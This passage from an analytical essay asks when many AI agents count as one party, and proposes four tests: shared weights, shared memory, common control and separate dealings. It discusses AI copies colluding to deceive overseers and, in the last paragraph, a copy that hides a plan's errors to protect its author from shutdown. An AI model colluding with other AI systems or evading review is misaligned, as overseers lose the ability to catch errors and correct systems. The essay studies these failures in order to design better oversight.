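Agents can be less varied than their number suggests. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, near-identical copies of a system called Agent-4 speed up AI research. *LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* (2025) classes this as a centralised path, although a great many agents take part. Tomašev and colleagues expected copies of one model to cooperate better than people do, partly because the copies would disagree less about their aims.

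Using copies of the same agent helps get work done but makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose each of three agents has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous plan. If their errors are independent, all three approve it one time in a million. If they are copies with the same weakness, all three approve it one time in a hundred, so the second and third agents add no protection.

Drexler discussed this problem as one of collusion. He thought AI systems could more easily deceive people together if they were few, had similar histories and aims, and could watch one another's repeated decisions. He recommended using many systems with different training, information and roles. Ten thousand copies of one model would be numerous enough but probably not diverse enough to meet his conditions.

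One company can also run all the agents. Evans and colleagues want AI systems in one institution to audit those in another as a check on power. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring program, for example. This check would be less useful if both institutions rented the same model, because the auditor might share the hiring program's bias and the model's owner could change both systems at once.

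An explosion spread over many agents could still be fast or dangerous. A better coordinator could make a network much more capable overnight. Drexler expected AI-assisted research to bring misuse and economic disruption sooner than people anticipated. Heylighen dismisses the fear that present language models want to eliminate humanity, but warns against agents that can copy themselves with variations. The danger, which requires a large population, is that the variants that spread best would become the most common and might compete with people for electricity.

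Evans and colleagues object that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. That is a fair criticism of policies that would work only against a single mind. It doesn't apply to a limit on training the most capable models, because the limit would apply to the developer whether the model later ran as one agent or a trillion.

### When many agents count as one

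Good's remark that the number of closely linked machines is "a matter of definition" suggests measuring how much they communicate, but that measure isn't enough. The Navier–Stokes agents may have exchanged only a few messages an hour, yet they shared a model and an employer. Drexler also distinguished a group from an individual by whether an outsider can choose to deal with one member or with its competitor.

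These considerations suggest four tests. The weights in the first are the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Test | What to check | What a positive result makes likely | OpenAI's 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Do all the agents run on the same trained model? | They have the same weaknesses and perhaps the same goals | Yes |
| Shared memory | How soon can every agent use what one has learned? | The group knows whatever any member knows | Partly |
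| Common control | Can one person or organisation stop or redirect them all? | One owner keeps the gains | Yes |
| No separate dealings | Are outsiders unable to hire one agent to work against another? | The group acts as one party | Probably |

The tests can give different answers, and which one matters depends on the question. Suppose that forty companies rent the same model and keep their data private. Their agents share weights but have separate memories and employers. They count as forty groups in terms of locality, though the company that owns the model could gain control of them all. Someone worried about a hidden flaw in the model would count them as one group. The opposite case is a laboratory that combines six different models under one manager, since it has one owner but six sets of weaknesses.

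Good's American and Russian oracles, once linked by satellite, could pass the memory test and still fail the control test.

Shared memory is also a matter of degree. Agents that pool their knowledge every night are separate workers during an hour-long task but close to a single worker during a year-long one.

Whether agents share goals is harder to observe, but developers could test it indirectly. They could plant errors in plans that one agent wrote, then ask a copy of that agent and an agent based on a different model to find them. If the copy regularly misses errors that the other agent catches, it should not count as a second reviewer. Developers could then tell both reviewers that reporting an error will get the author shut down. If the copy then reports fewer errors but the other agent does not, the copy is probably protecting the author, and the two should count as one party even if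 they rarely communicate.
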